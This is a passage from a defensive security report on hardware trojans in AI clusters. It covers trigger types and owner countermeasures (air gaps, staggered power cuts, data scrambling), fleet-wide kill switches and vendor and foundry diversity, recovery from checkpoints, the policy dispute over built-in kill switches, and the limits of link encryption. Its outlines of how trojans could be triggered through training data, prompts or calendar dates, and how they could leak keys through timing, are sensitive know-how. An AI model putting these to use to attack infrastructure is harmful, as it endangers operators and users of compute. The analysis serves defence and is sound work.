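### What a cluster's owner can block

A cluster's owner can't add guard wires or sensors to finished chips, but can control the network, the data and the power supply. The table uses the coverage grades introduced earlier, which are judgments based on how each trigger works, not measurements.

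| Trigger | Air gap | Staggered power cuts | Scrambling or encrypting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command from an outside network | Prevents | Does nothing | Limits |
| Pattern in training data or prompts | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits |
| Regular counter that needs power to keep its count | Does nothing | Prevents, if the cuts are frequent enough | Does nothing |
| Counter with non-volatile memory | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
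| Calendar date | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Temperature or voltage | Limits | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| None | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |

An air gap disconnects the cluster from all outside networks, so a remote command can't reach it. It also stops outsiders from running programs on the cluster, which is the access an attacker needs to activate a trigger like A2's. A cloud provider gives attackers that access if it lets strangers run their own code. Even then, activation may be unreliable. Moschos, Monrose and Keromytis, in *Towards Practical Fabrication Stage Attacks Using Interrupt-Resilient Hardware Trojans*, observe that a processor switches between programs at unpredictable moments, which can disrupt a trigger. However, they also introduce trojans that tolerate these interruptions, so an owner shouldn't rely on interruptions to prevent activation.

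An air gap may not protect an AI cluster from data-triggered trojans. *Bomberman* (Trippel et al.) says these trojans can't target air-gapped machines because the attacker has to interact with the chip after its installation, but an attacker can do that indirectly through training data. Much of this data comes from the public internet, where an attacker can publish a page containing the trigger, and the owner's staff may then carry it across the air gap. If a cluster answers prompts from the public, an attacker can simply send the trigger in a prompt.

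The attacker still has to predict, perhaps years ahead, what the data will look like when it reaches the infected chip. Filtering might remove the page that carries the signal. Text is also converted to numbers, one per token, before the accelerator processes it, and most of the values inside the model depend on weights that don't yet exist when the foundry makes the chip. The host processor and network card may handle the original text, so an attacker can more easily predict the patterns that will appear there.

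An owner could make the token numbers harder to predict by assigning them at random and rearranging the model's lookup table to match. Like the scrambled squaring unit, the model would still give the same answers. This would help only against a trojan that looks for particular token numbers. Encryption hides data more thoroughly from chips that merely carry it, such as switches, although packet sizes, destinations and timing remain visible.

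Physical triggers are harder to rule out. Cooling and power equipment can keep conditions within a normal range, but a trojan might respond to something inside that range. Yang and colleagues found that A2 took more activity to trigger at high temperatures, and they note that an attacker could make temperature part of the trigger. A chip's temperature depends partly on its workload, and outsiders can influence the workload on a shared cluster.

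### Staggered restarts

Cutting power to a whole server is a cruder version of Waksman and Sethumadhavan's resets, but the switch is outside the untrusted chip, so the foundry can't disable it. An owner could run new accelerators for 30 days, confirm that they work, and from then on cut their power at least once every 30 days, a few servers at a time to keep the cluster running. If each server loses an hour of work per cut, the cluster loses about 0.14% of its capacity.

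The power must be completely off, because restarting the software may leave the chips powered, and a management controller usually keeps running on standby power while the server is plugged in. The 30-day trial also rules out only effects that the owner would notice. A trojan could start leaking data on the second day without affecting any result.

*Bomberman* describes six kinds of timer and finds that power resets reliably stop only the regular ones, which count by fixed steps at fixed intervals. Other timers might count an irregular event in the chip's work. A power cut erases that count too, but the owner doesn't know how often to cut the power, because a timer that would have taken two months to finish during the trial might take two days under a different workload. The researchers' tool detects all six kinds, but it examines the design before manufacture, so it would miss a trojan added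 at the foundry.

Imeson, Nejati and colleagues (2016), in *Non-Deterministic Timers for Hardware Trojan Activation*, went further by building randomness into the timer. Their design needs only a few bits of non-volatile memory and has to keep its other data only briefly between power cuts. They report that existing countermeasures can't practically detect or disable it, and that the attacker still has fairly precise control over when it activates. The overview's argument that non-volatile memory would arouse suspicion is weak here, because it relies on other people in the design process noticing the memory, and an attacker at the foundry works after they have finished.

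### Timing a fleet-wide attack without a signal

A kill switch depends more on timing than the other payloads do, because if chips fail one by one, the owner has time to react. Leaks and false results can begin on different chips at different times and still succeed.

An attacker doesn't need to send a signal to activate a whole fleet. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a foundry attack that later begins automatically in every infected chip, without the foundry having to track them. Simple counters would not activate all the chips at once. If an owner installs accelerators over six months, their counters start up to six months apart, and staggered restarts spread them out further. Clock error matters much less, since two clocks that differ by 50 parts per million drift apart by less than an hour in two years.

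Using a calendar date as the trigger avoids the problem of different starting times. Servers keep the date through a power cut, usually with a small battery, and dates also appear in log files and ordinary data. A trojan that can read the date could act across the fleet at almost the same moment, despite an air gap and regular restarts. Only one chip would need to read the date, because it could signal the others over the cluster's internal network.

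An isolated cluster could set a different false date on each group of servers. This would disrupt software that relies on accurate time and wouldn't hide dates in the data, but it might still spread an otherwise simultaneous shutdown over weeks.

A fixed date also has disadvantages for the attacker, who must choose it before the chips leave the foundry and can't cancel it afterwards. Chips of the same design would fail on that day wherever they were, including in the attacker's own country. An attacker who wants to save the shutdown for a crisis needs a way to send the chips a command, and an air gap makes that much harder.

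## Fleet-wide kill switches: supplier diversity, spare capacity and recovery

Once a trigger has reached the chips, the owner can no longer prevent the shutdown. The damage then depends on how much of the cluster keeps working and how quickly the owner can replace the rest. Both vary with how the trojan disables the chips.

### Four ways to disable a cluster

| Form of attack | What still works | What the owner needs |
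|---|---|---|
| Permanent destruction | Saved data and any chips without the trojan | New chips from a clean source |
| Reversible halt | Possibly everything, after a restart | A way to restart the chips and keep the trigger from them |
| Gradual wear | Most chips at any given moment | Failure records good enough to show a pattern |
| Network chips only | Accelerators, cut off from one another | Switches and network cards from another source |

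After permanent destruction, no restart or software update helps, and spare machines with the same trojan will fail once they meet the trigger.

A reversible halt leaves the chips intact, so the attacker can offer to restart them in return for money or a political concession. Turning the power off and on might also revive them, but a date trigger or a repeated command could halt them again. An owner who gets the cluster running after such an attack should use the time to copy data off it and finish urgent work. A halt may look like destruction in the first hours, which is a good reason not to scrap the chips right away.

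A trojan that wears chips out gradually is hard to distinguish from ordinary hardware failure. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures in AI clusters, cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI infrastructure, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. Without repairs, a fleet that lost 2% of its chips a month would have 78% left after a year, while one that lost 5% would have 54%. A trojan that raised losses from 2% to 5% a month would therefore remove about a quarter of the fleet's original capacity over the year, and no single month would look abnormal.

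Chip failures could also have an innocent cause. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs in training, heavy training workloads can activate defects in marginal chips that would probably have passed the factory's stress tests. The owner's best evidence is a comparison of failure rates by vendor, chip design and hours of use. If one vendor's chips start failing much faster than another's on the same work, that is suspicious, although the design may be less reliable.

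An owner could prepare for an attack on the chips in network switches by keeping a complete second set of switches from another vendor, which would cost far less than a second set of accelerators. In a fat tree, a common network layout, 5k²/4 switches with k ports each provide k³/4 connections. With 64 ports, 5,120 switches provide 65,536 connections, or about one switch for every 13. Keeping spare network cards is harder, because large clusters often have one for every accelerator. Technicians would also have to reconnect tens of thousands of cables before training could resume.

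### How a few dead chips stop a training run

In data-parallel training, the accelerators add up their proposed changes to the weights at the end of every step and all apply the same total. None can start the next step until the sum is complete, so one missing contribution holds up the rest. If the model's layers are also spread over many chips, a dead chip removes part of the model. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a 504-GPU cluster, gives this tight synchronization as the reason a single GPU failure can interrupt a whole job.

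Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each of N parts fails on average once in T hours, the first failure comes after about T/N hours. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that even if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure in less than half an hour.

Operators have become good at handling such failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta had 419 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. Automated recovery still kept the cluster doing useful training more than 90% of the time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a more recent job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95–97% of its time training. In that job, faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory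 caused 155 interruptions, and faulty GPU computation caused 50.

In these runs, the software could remove the broken machine, bring in a healthy one and continue from the last checkpoint. A kill switch that disables a third of the accelerators at once leaves too few healthy machines to replace the broken ones.

A slower attack could do almost as much harm to training with far fewer chips. Suppose, for illustration, that each failure takes ten minutes of recovery and repeated work, and that failures are evenly spaced. The cluster trains two-thirds of the time if a failure occurs every 30 minutes, one-third of the time if one occurs every 15 minutes, and makes no progress if one occurs every ten minutes. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, one failure every ten minutes would disable about 4.3% of them in a month, which is still within IBM's range. A trojan could therefore stop a training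 run without producing an alarming monthly total.

The owner can limit the damage from this attack by changing the software. If the cluster holds many complete copies of the model, the copy with the dead chip can drop out while the others continue. The owner can also divide the cluster among several smaller jobs, so that one failure interrupts only one of them. Inference is more robust because each group of chips usually serves its own users and doesn't wait for the rest of the fleet.

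### Encryption, egress limits and result checks

Most security measures for AI clusters protect or limit the data that chips send, so they do little to stop a kill switch from disabling the chips. Link encryption stops a network switch from reading or secretly altering data, but the switch can still drop every packet. An egress limit, a hardware-enforced cap on outgoing data, may delay the theft of a model for years, but it doesn't block a shutdown command, which travels inward and can be a few bytes long. A trojan can also be set to trigger on a certain date, without any command.

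Checking results reveals a shutdown only because no result arrives. Requiring unanimous answers makes a shutdown easier to cause, as the three-vendor example showed.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to protect AI developers against the most capable states. Its goals include confidentiality, integrity and availability. It sets a hard limit on bandwidth to protect the weights. For availability, it recommends choosing components that several suppliers can provide and asks for a diverse supply base "where feasible." Where the market offers too few suppliers, it asks for other safeguards but doesn't specify them. The standard acknowledges that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install backdoors that bypass every other security mechanism.

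The standard requires accelerators to detect tampering and allows them to respond by erasing sensitive data. A trojan could therefore cause an outage by setting off a false tampering alarm that makes the chips erase the keys or weights they are using. To recover, the owner would need copies stored elsewhere.

### How much spare capacity to buy

Suppose a cluster needs capacity N, and the owner buys a total of C, divided equally among v independent vendors. Losing one vendor leaves C(v − 1)/v. For that to equal N, the owner has to buy

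C = N × v/(v − 1).

| Vendors | Capacity to buy for full output after losing one | Output after losing one, with no spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times the need | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 4 | 1.33 times | 75% |
| 5 | 1.25 times | 80% |

These figures measure useful work rather than the number of chips, because accelerators from different vendors run at different speeds. They also assume that every vendor supplies an equal share. If the largest vendor supplies a share s, the owner has to buy N/(1 − s) to survive losing it. A cluster that gets 70% of its capacity from one vendor therefore needs 3.3 times its normal requirement. With equal shares, surviving the loss of two vendors takes v/(v − 2) times the requirement, or three times with three vendors.

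The spare capacity can run experiments or other work that the owner is willing to abandon in an emergency, but it no longer counts as spare if paying customers come to depend on it.

The calculation applies separately to each kind of component that can stop the cluster. Buying three brands of accelerator gives no protection against a kill switch in the network switches if those are all one brand. The same is true of management controllers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, warns in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) that a compromise there can cascade across a cluster. Equipment other than chips matters too. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes tampering with cables, cooling and power systems among the neglected threats to AI data centers.

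Adding vendors also raises the risk of a leak, as the earlier calculation showed. But spare accelerators don't add to that risk while they run work that doesn't need the secret model. The owner can load the model's weights onto them after an attack, when getting the model running again may matter more than the added leak risk.

### One foundry behind most of the vendors

The spare-capacity rule works only if an attack on one vendor does not affect the others. However, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all leading accelerators, so an attack at the foundry could affect several vendors at once.

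| Chips in use or on sale in 2026 | Main foundry |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, AMD's MI350 series, Amazon's Trainium3, Microsoft's Maia 200 | TSMC |
| Google's TPUs | TSMC, according to the trade press |
| Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator | TSMC, although Intel has factories of its own |
| Broadcom's Tomahawk switch chips, NVIDIA's switch chips | TSMC |
| AMD's EPYC and NVIDIA's Grace host processors | TSMC |
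| Intel's Xeon 6 host processors | Intel |
| Huawei's Ascend accelerators | Mainly SMIC, in China |

Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which is about as much vendor diversity as any AI developer has. This diversity would help greatly if only one of those designs contained a trojan. But if an attacker could alter everything TSMC makes, all three fleets might stop on the same day, along with the network switches that connect them. Buying 1.5 or 2 times the required capacity from these vendors would not help in that case, because the attacker could disable the spare chips too.

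Buying chips from several vendors that share a foundry offers real protection against a limited attacker inside the foundry, but very little against the foundry itself or a state that controls it. A lone engineer might have access to only one customer's layout, in which case the other vendors' chips would keep working. An intruder in the foundry's central file storage could reach many layouts, but would have to understand each one well enough to add a working kill switch.

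A second factory owned by the same foundry gives only partial protection. TSMC makes some of its chips in Arizona, but if the attacker altered the layout before TSMC made the masks, chips from both Arizona and Taiwan would contain the same trojan.

If TSMC were the attacker, an owner would have few alternatives with comparable performance. Intel's host processors would keep working, but they run even small models slowly. Memory supply is somewhat more diverse because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have their own factories, but TSMC makes the logic layer at the bottom of SK Hynix's newest stacks. Samsung makes some AI chips and has agreed to make more, but none of these chips has a large share of the training market. A different foundry makes Huawei's accelerators, but an owner in the United States or an allied country would be replacing one suspected state attacker with another.

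Most owners therefore cannot get full capacity from a second foundry. A more realistic plan is to decide which work must continue after an attack, perhaps the tenth of the cluster's output that serves hospitals or the military, and buy enough hardware from another foundry to run only that work.

### Checkpoints, software and reserve hardware

Recovery starts with a recent checkpoint, a saved copy of the training run's state, including the weights and the running averages that the training method uses to adjust them. For a model with a trillion parameters, a checkpoint can be about 14 terabytes, which takes about 23 minutes to copy at 10 gigabytes a second.

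The copy must be somewhere the kill switch can't reach. Storage servers contain processors, network cards and drive controllers that may come from the same foundry as the accelerators. Even an ordinary firmware bug caused a growing number of solid-state drives to fail in the 32,000-GPU job. An owner could copy a checkpoint to tape or disks once a day and then disconnect them, so that a kill switch could destroy at most a day's training.

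Extra copies also create a risk of theft. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is a portable copy of the model as well as a means of recovery, and recommends strict access controls for the systems that store it. The owner should encrypt the offline copies and must keep the key where it will survive the attack, because the backup can't be decrypted if the only key was in a destroyed chip.

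The surviving vendor's chips must then be able to use the checkpoint. A large training program contains code written for a particular accelerator and divides the model to suit that accelerator's memory and network, so another vendor's chips may need different code, a different division of the model and different number formats. An owner can prepare by saving checkpoints in a hardware-independent format and regularly running real work on every vendor's chips.

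Teams that postpone this until the emergency will probably lose a lot of time. *SIGMA* (2025), a study of training on newly introduced accelerators, describes frequent disruptions that lengthen training and erode users' confidence in the system. Switching to an established rival would be easier than debugging a new product, but a team new to it would still face some of the same problems. Poor recovery wastes time even on familiar hardware. *ReviveMoE* cites a review in which failures took up 56% of the time Meta spent training its OPT-175B model.

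Older accelerators can serve as a reserve. They may predate the attacker's access to the foundry, and some came from a different foundry. For example, Samsung made the GPUs in NVIDIA's A40 and A10 data-center cards, which date from 2020 and 2021. Each card is more than ten times slower at training arithmetic than a Blackwell GPU, so these cards could keep a service running but couldn't take over a large training run.

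Keeping the reserve unplugged stops counters that need power and shields the chips from shutdown commands. It doesn't protect them from a calendar trigger, since they may receive the date when the owner switches them on. The owner also needs to test the reserve, which exposes it to conditions that might activate a trojan. Testing a small sample at a time, on an isolated network, limits the exposure. After an attack, the owner should start the reserve in small groups for the same reason.

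Replacing compromised chips is slow because an advanced chip spends months in the factory before packaging and testing. The owner also wouldn't want more chips made with the compromised masks. The foundry could make new masks from the designer's clean file, if the designer and owner still trusted it. Moving to another foundry means adapting the design to a different manufacturing process. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. A move between foundries could take about as long.

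Even with a trusted source, a fleet takes time to rebuild. If the vendor took four months to begin deliveries and then supplied 10,000 accelerators a month, an owner who had lost 100,000 would wait 14 months for the last replacement. Other victims of the same trojan would compete for those deliveries.

### The dispute over built-in kill switches

Some policymakers want chips to contain a disabling function to enforce export controls. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (May 2025) described a plan by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who had designed chips. Foster wanted regulators to require that advanced AI chips report their location and be unable to start without a proper export license. He acknowledged that the second requirement would be technically harder.

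The Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group introduced later that month, dealt with location, not startup. One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal from a server at a known place and time the chip's authenticated reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is within a certain distance of the server. This check doesn't require the ability to switch the chip off.

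In August 2025, after Chinese authorities had questioned the security of its products, NVIDIA published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." The company argued that a hardware kill switch is a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors," because anyone who learns to operate it gains the same power as the government that ordered it. The company also objected that the switch would be permanent and outside the customer's control, unlike a phone's remote-wipe feature, which the user chooses to turn on.

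NVIDIA's historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the company argues that the mere existence of the government's access undermined public confidence.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act replied that the bill didn't contain what NVIDIA was criticizing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill calls for neither kill switches nor geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), interprets the draft as prohibiting features that disable chips without due process. The supporters are right about the bill, but NVIDIA's argument still applies to Foster's proposal to stop unlicensed chips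 from starting.

Lawmakers have since made the exclusion more explicit. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill in March 2026. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, which supports the bill, says that the required mechanisms must not affect how the chips function. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered similar language for the annual defense bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism," or to require physical changes to hardware for location checks. This is weaker than a ban on kill switches because it only avoids directing the Secretary to require them.

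The issue was still open in early December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on December 3 that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip-export bills that committee members wanted in the year-end defense package. On November 30, NVIDIA had announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of GPUs. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

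According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, Foster still plans to require a license to operate an advanced GPU. He intends to propose a stricter bill in the new year that would let the chip connect only after a check of that license.

A licensing system of this kind would give attackers a second way to halt the whole fleet. An attacker who stole the licensing authority's signing key, or took its servers offline, might stop chips that had no trojan. An attacker at the foundry would also have less to build, because the chip would already contain a circuit that can disable it, and the trojan would only have to activate that circuit. If the license needed regular renewal over the internet, the owner would have to give up the air gap or find a way to carry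 renewals across it.

Rejecting such a system would remove those risks but would not stop the foundry from adding its own kill switch. NVIDIA's assurance that its chips have no kill switches covers the designs it sends to TSMC, but a trojan added at the factory would not be in those designs.

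## Link encryption: what it protects and where it stops

Link encryption can't keep a cluster running after a kill switch is triggered, but it can greatly reduce the number of chips that can read or alter a model. A network switch only has to deliver data, so it can work without a key, but an accelerator needs one because it has to compute on the data. How well encryption protects against a trojan therefore depends on whether the infected chip holds a key.

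### The path of one block of gradients

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts data whenever it leaves a protected chip. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports that the mode encrypts the host processor's memory, the PCIe connection between host and GPU, and NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Data in the GPU's cores and the GPU's own memory is unencrypted. For example, the GPUs in an eight-GPU Blackwell server exchange gradients, the proposed changes to the weights, during training. In this mode, the gradients are encrypted as they travel between GPUs but not while a GPU computes or stores them.

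| Where the block is | State | Chips with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Sending GPU and its memory | Plain | None needed |
| NVLink and its switches | Encrypted | The two GPUs |
| PCIe | Encrypted | GPU and host processor |
| Host processor | Plain inside the chip, encrypted in its memory | Host processor |
| Network between servers | Depends on the setup | Host processor, network card or every switch |
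| Receiving GPU and its memory | Plain | None needed |

A block of data that stays in the server needs only NVLink. A block sent to another server may also pass through the host processor and a network card, so the owner has to decide where along that path encryption starts.

If the host's software encrypts the block, the plain data never reaches the network card. But according to an IEEE presentation on network security, software encryption can't keep up with links faster than about 100 gigabits a second. Network hardware can encrypt the data instead, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA's DOCA networking software offers encryption at up to 800 gigabits a second. If the network card encrypts the block, though, it handles both the plain data and the key, so a trojan in the card could read both.

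MACsec, a common encryption standard for Ethernet, usually protects one hop at a time. Each switch decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the next hop, so the encryption protects against someone tapping a cable but not against a trojan in a switch.

### A trojan in a switch or cable

Encryption works best when the infected chip carries data but doesn't have the key. Examples are a Blackwell NVLink switch and the small chips that boost the signal in some cables. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025) that NVIDIA uses AES-GCM, a standard encryption method, with 256-bit keys. The sender also attaches an authentication tag, a short code calculated from the encrypted message and the key. The receiver calculates the tag again and rejects the message if the two differ. Both ends count the messages, so the receiver also rejects a valid message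 that a switch has recorded and sent again.

Without the tag, someone could alter AES-GCM traffic and predict the result, which Nertney and Mandakolathur consider highly improbable. AES-GCM combines the message with a stream of random-looking bits, so flipping one bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. A trojan that recognized the layout of the data could reverse the sign of a gradient it couldn't read. With the tag, the receiver would detect the change. A random guess at a 128-bit tag, the usual length, has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of being right.

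Authenticated encryption prevents this trojan from reading weights or falsifying results, but the trojan can still drop every message, or alter one bit of each so that the receiver rejects them all. The errors would show which link is faulty, whereas a falsified gradient on an unprotected link might leave no trace. NVIDIA's design excludes denial-of-service attacks from the threats it addresses.

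All of this assumes the cryptography is sound. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026), the two companies said each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms but said the weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards.

### Volume and timing

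An infected switch can still observe how much data passes through it, when, and between which chips. In data-parallel training, this can reveal the size of the model. A common way to add up gradients is to pass pieces of them around a ring of N accelerators. If the model has P weights and each gradient takes b bytes, every accelerator sends

B = 2 × (N − 1)/N × P × b

bytes per step. For eight accelerators and a model with 10 billion weights, at 2 bytes per gradient, that is 35 gigabytes each. A trojan that counted the bytes could work backwards to the 10 billion. Pauses in the traffic would also show when training had stopped for a checkpoint or a failure.

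This information is worth much less than the weights, but it can help an attacker choose when to attack. A trojan in a switch could use traffic volume as its trigger and wait until a long training run was well under way.

The usual remedy is to pad messages and send dummy data at a steady rate. A 2023 amendment to MACsec supports this kind of privacy protection. This approach suits a link between buildings that has spare capacity. Inside a cluster, the dummy data would compete with the accelerators' traffic.

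Timing signals become more dangerous if an accelerator and a switch both contain trojans. Suppose a training step takes ten seconds, and the infected accelerator leaks one bit per step by sending a message slightly early or late. At that rate, leaking a model with a trillion 2-byte weights would take about 5 million years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take 43 minutes. The switch could then decrypt the traffic protected by that key and forge valid tags.

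Changing the keys every few minutes would defeat such a slow channel. But if the trojan also weakened the random numbers the accelerator uses to make its keys, the switch might be able to compute each new key. The owner also can't rely on the infected accelerator to disguise its own timing, so a separate guard device would have to do that.

### A trojan inside the encrypted endpoint

A trojan in the accelerator has access to the unencrypted weights, so link encryption does nothing against it. *Secure Execution with Components from Untrusted Foundries* (Simha, Narahari and colleagues) describes the same problem in processors that keep their programs encrypted in memory. The processor must have the decryption keys, and a hidden circuit can write them out to other parts of the machine.

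Link encryption does not make it harder for a trojan to falsify results. An infected accelerator can calculate a wrong gradient, encrypt it correctly and attach a valid tag. The tag shows which chip sent the gradient, so it would help the owner find the infected chip if another check revealed the error. A trojan in the accelerator's memory could also alter the data before the accelerator encrypts it.

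Confidential computing also uses attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and firmware state before the owner's system releases any secrets. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that each GPU signs this proof with a private key fused into it during manufacture. A GPU with a trojan would pass, because its identity and firmware are genuine, and the system could then release the model's decryption key for use on it. If the trojan leaked the signing key, the attacker might also be able to pass off a counterfeit device as a real GPU.

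On current NVIDIA systems, the host processor is also an endpoint of the encrypted link. Its software agrees on a session key with the GPU's firmware, so a trojan in the host processor could read what passes between them. The SL5 draft standard (Thiergart and colleagues) aims to remove this access by requiring data to stay encrypted from its origin until it is inside the accelerator. The accelerator must block the host from the memory involved before decrypting anything, and must encrypt the results before restoring access.

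They note that Blackwell doesn't yet meet this requirement, because its memory isolation depends on the host processor. An accelerator that met it would protect the model from a trojan in the host, but not from one in the accelerator itself.

### Switches that add up gradients

The draft also requires encryption on every connection between accelerators that handle protected models. This conflicts with a popular way of speeding up training. NVIDIA's NVLink switches contain circuits, called SHARP, that add up gradients as they pass through. Each GPU sends its gradients to the switch once, and the switch returns the total, so the GPUs don't have to add them up. In a ring of eight GPUs, each would send 1.75 times as much data, so the switch cuts outgoing traffic by about 43%. NVIDIA's Quantum-X800 switches do the same across the larger network between servers.

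A switch can't add up gradients encrypted under AES-GCM. Adding two encrypted messages doesn't produce the encrypted sum, and without a key the switch couldn't make a valid authentication tag for the total. The owner must either give the switch access to the gradients or have the accelerators add them up.

NVIDIA has tried both. In Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, it removed NVLink encryption from the protected eight-GPU mode to improve performance and extended attestation to the switches. Attestation confirms that a switch is genuine and correctly configured, but a switch with a trojan added at the foundry would still pass and could then read or change every gradient.

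Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, and the switches have no key. Verma and Drean report that this disables the switches' summing feature in confidential mode, so the GPUs exchange encrypted data and do the additions themselves. This is much safer against an infected switch than an arrangement in which switches can read the data.

Rubin, Blackwell's successor, offers both encrypted connections and switches that can add numbers. Before using the two together, an owner should find out whether the switches receive the encryption keys. The same question applies to other suppliers. VentureBeat contrasts NVIDIA's approach, which builds confidential computing into every component, with AMD's emphasis on open standards such as UALink for its Helios racks. The SL5 draft lists both UALink and NVLink among the connections that need encryption.

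A third option, in principle, is for accelerators to hide their gradients behind random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose one accelerator has a gradient of 5, another has 7, and they share a mask of 100. The first adds the mask and sends 105, and the second subtracts it and sends −93. The switch adds these and gets 12, the correct sum, without receiving either gradient. Real masks would have to be random over the whole range of possible values. They would also need whole-number arithmetic, because the floating-point numbers that accelerators normally use would lose small gradients to rounding.

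Masking protects only the secrecy of the data. The switch still calculates the total, so a trojan in the switch could make it return a wrong total, and an ordinary authentication tag can't detect the error.

### The cost of encryption

Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil sells private AI computing, measured the slowdown from confidential mode on single eight-GPU servers. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights was 18% slower on Hopper and 21% slower on Blackwell, with a different model on each. Training only a small set of added weights was 30–32% slower, because the fixed overhead was spread over less computation. They did one run per setting, and results from fine-tuning on one server may not predict the slowdown in a large training run.

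Encrypting NVLink seems to cause little of the slowdown. Each exchange between GPUs took an extra 10–15 microseconds on Blackwell and 9–13 on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt the link. Large transfers kept 89% of their normal speed on Blackwell and 94% on Hopper. Communication between the host processor and the GPUs slowed more. Fast transfers from the host dropped to about a fifth of their usual speed, partly because the host encrypts the data in software.

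Software designed for confidential mode can avoid much of this cost. In NVIDIA's own inference tests on Blackwell, throughput fell by 1.0–7.5%. Verma and Drean found that with software not adapted to the mode, the delay between output tokens more than doubled when a large model served one request at a time.

### Two encryptors between sites

Some companies train a single model across several data centers. Microsoft, for example, connects its sites with dedicated optical fiber, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept traffic on such links or secretly insert themselves between the two ends.

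For links between sites, the SL5 draft requires at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues base this on the "Rule of Two" from a US National Security Agency program that protects classified data with commercial products. The inner device encrypts the traffic and the outer device encrypts it again, so the traffic stays encrypted even if the inner device sends out unencrypted data or the outer one leaks its key. A compromised inner device could still signal through timing, unless the outer one evens out the traffic.

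The draft counts suppliers as different if different companies make the encryptors. This requirement is meant to protect against flaws specific to one supplier, such as a mistake in firmware or key management. But two companies can use the same foundry or buy the same encryption chip, and a single attack at the foundry could then defeat both layers of encryption.

As in the three-vendor example, suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each supplier separately and a 2% chance of compromising a foundry, which would expose every supplier that uses it. The attacker can also tap the fiber.

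| Encryptors | Attacker can read the traffic | Attacker can cut the connection |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Two in series, same foundry | 2.2% | 11.6% |
| Two in series, separate foundries | 0.5% | 13.3% |
| Two separate routes, each with two in series, all from different suppliers and foundries | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Using separate foundries cuts the risk of a leak by more than three-quarters. But two encryptors in series are easier to shut down than one, because either can block the traffic. A second route largely solves this if it can carry the full load and uses different suppliers. If both routes used the same pair of suppliers, one kill switch could still block both. The draft leaves open how to provide backups for encryptors that stop all traffic when they fail.

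Simha and colleagues apply the same idea to foundries. In their design, two chips from different foundries each remove one layer of encryption from a program, so a leak requires both foundries to collude. To make collusion less likely, they suggest using foundries in different countries and programmable chips whose eventual purpose the foundry can't guess. They also suggest loading the keys after manufacture so that the foundry can't know them in advance, although a trojan could still leak them later.

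The paper describes a concept and reports no performance measurements, and its design detects a stalled chip but does not prevent the stall. But the precautions are well suited to encryptors, which are far simpler than accelerators and needed in much smaller numbers in a cluster. An owner who follows the SL5 draft should also ask both suppliers which foundry makes each chip that handles keys or unencrypted data.

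Thiergart and colleagues would bar direct network connections between the isolated areas that hold protected weights, rather than rely on paired encryptors to protect a model in transit. Their draft requires any transfer too large for an area's limit on outgoing data to travel on encrypted physical media. This could rule out the way companies now train across several sites. The draft suggests that sites might train separately and exchange updates once a day on physical media, but calls this speculative. It leaves open whether any long-distance connection can be made safe against a powerful state, even with several encryptors in a row.

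## Exfiltration across the cluster boundary: bandwidth limits and shielding

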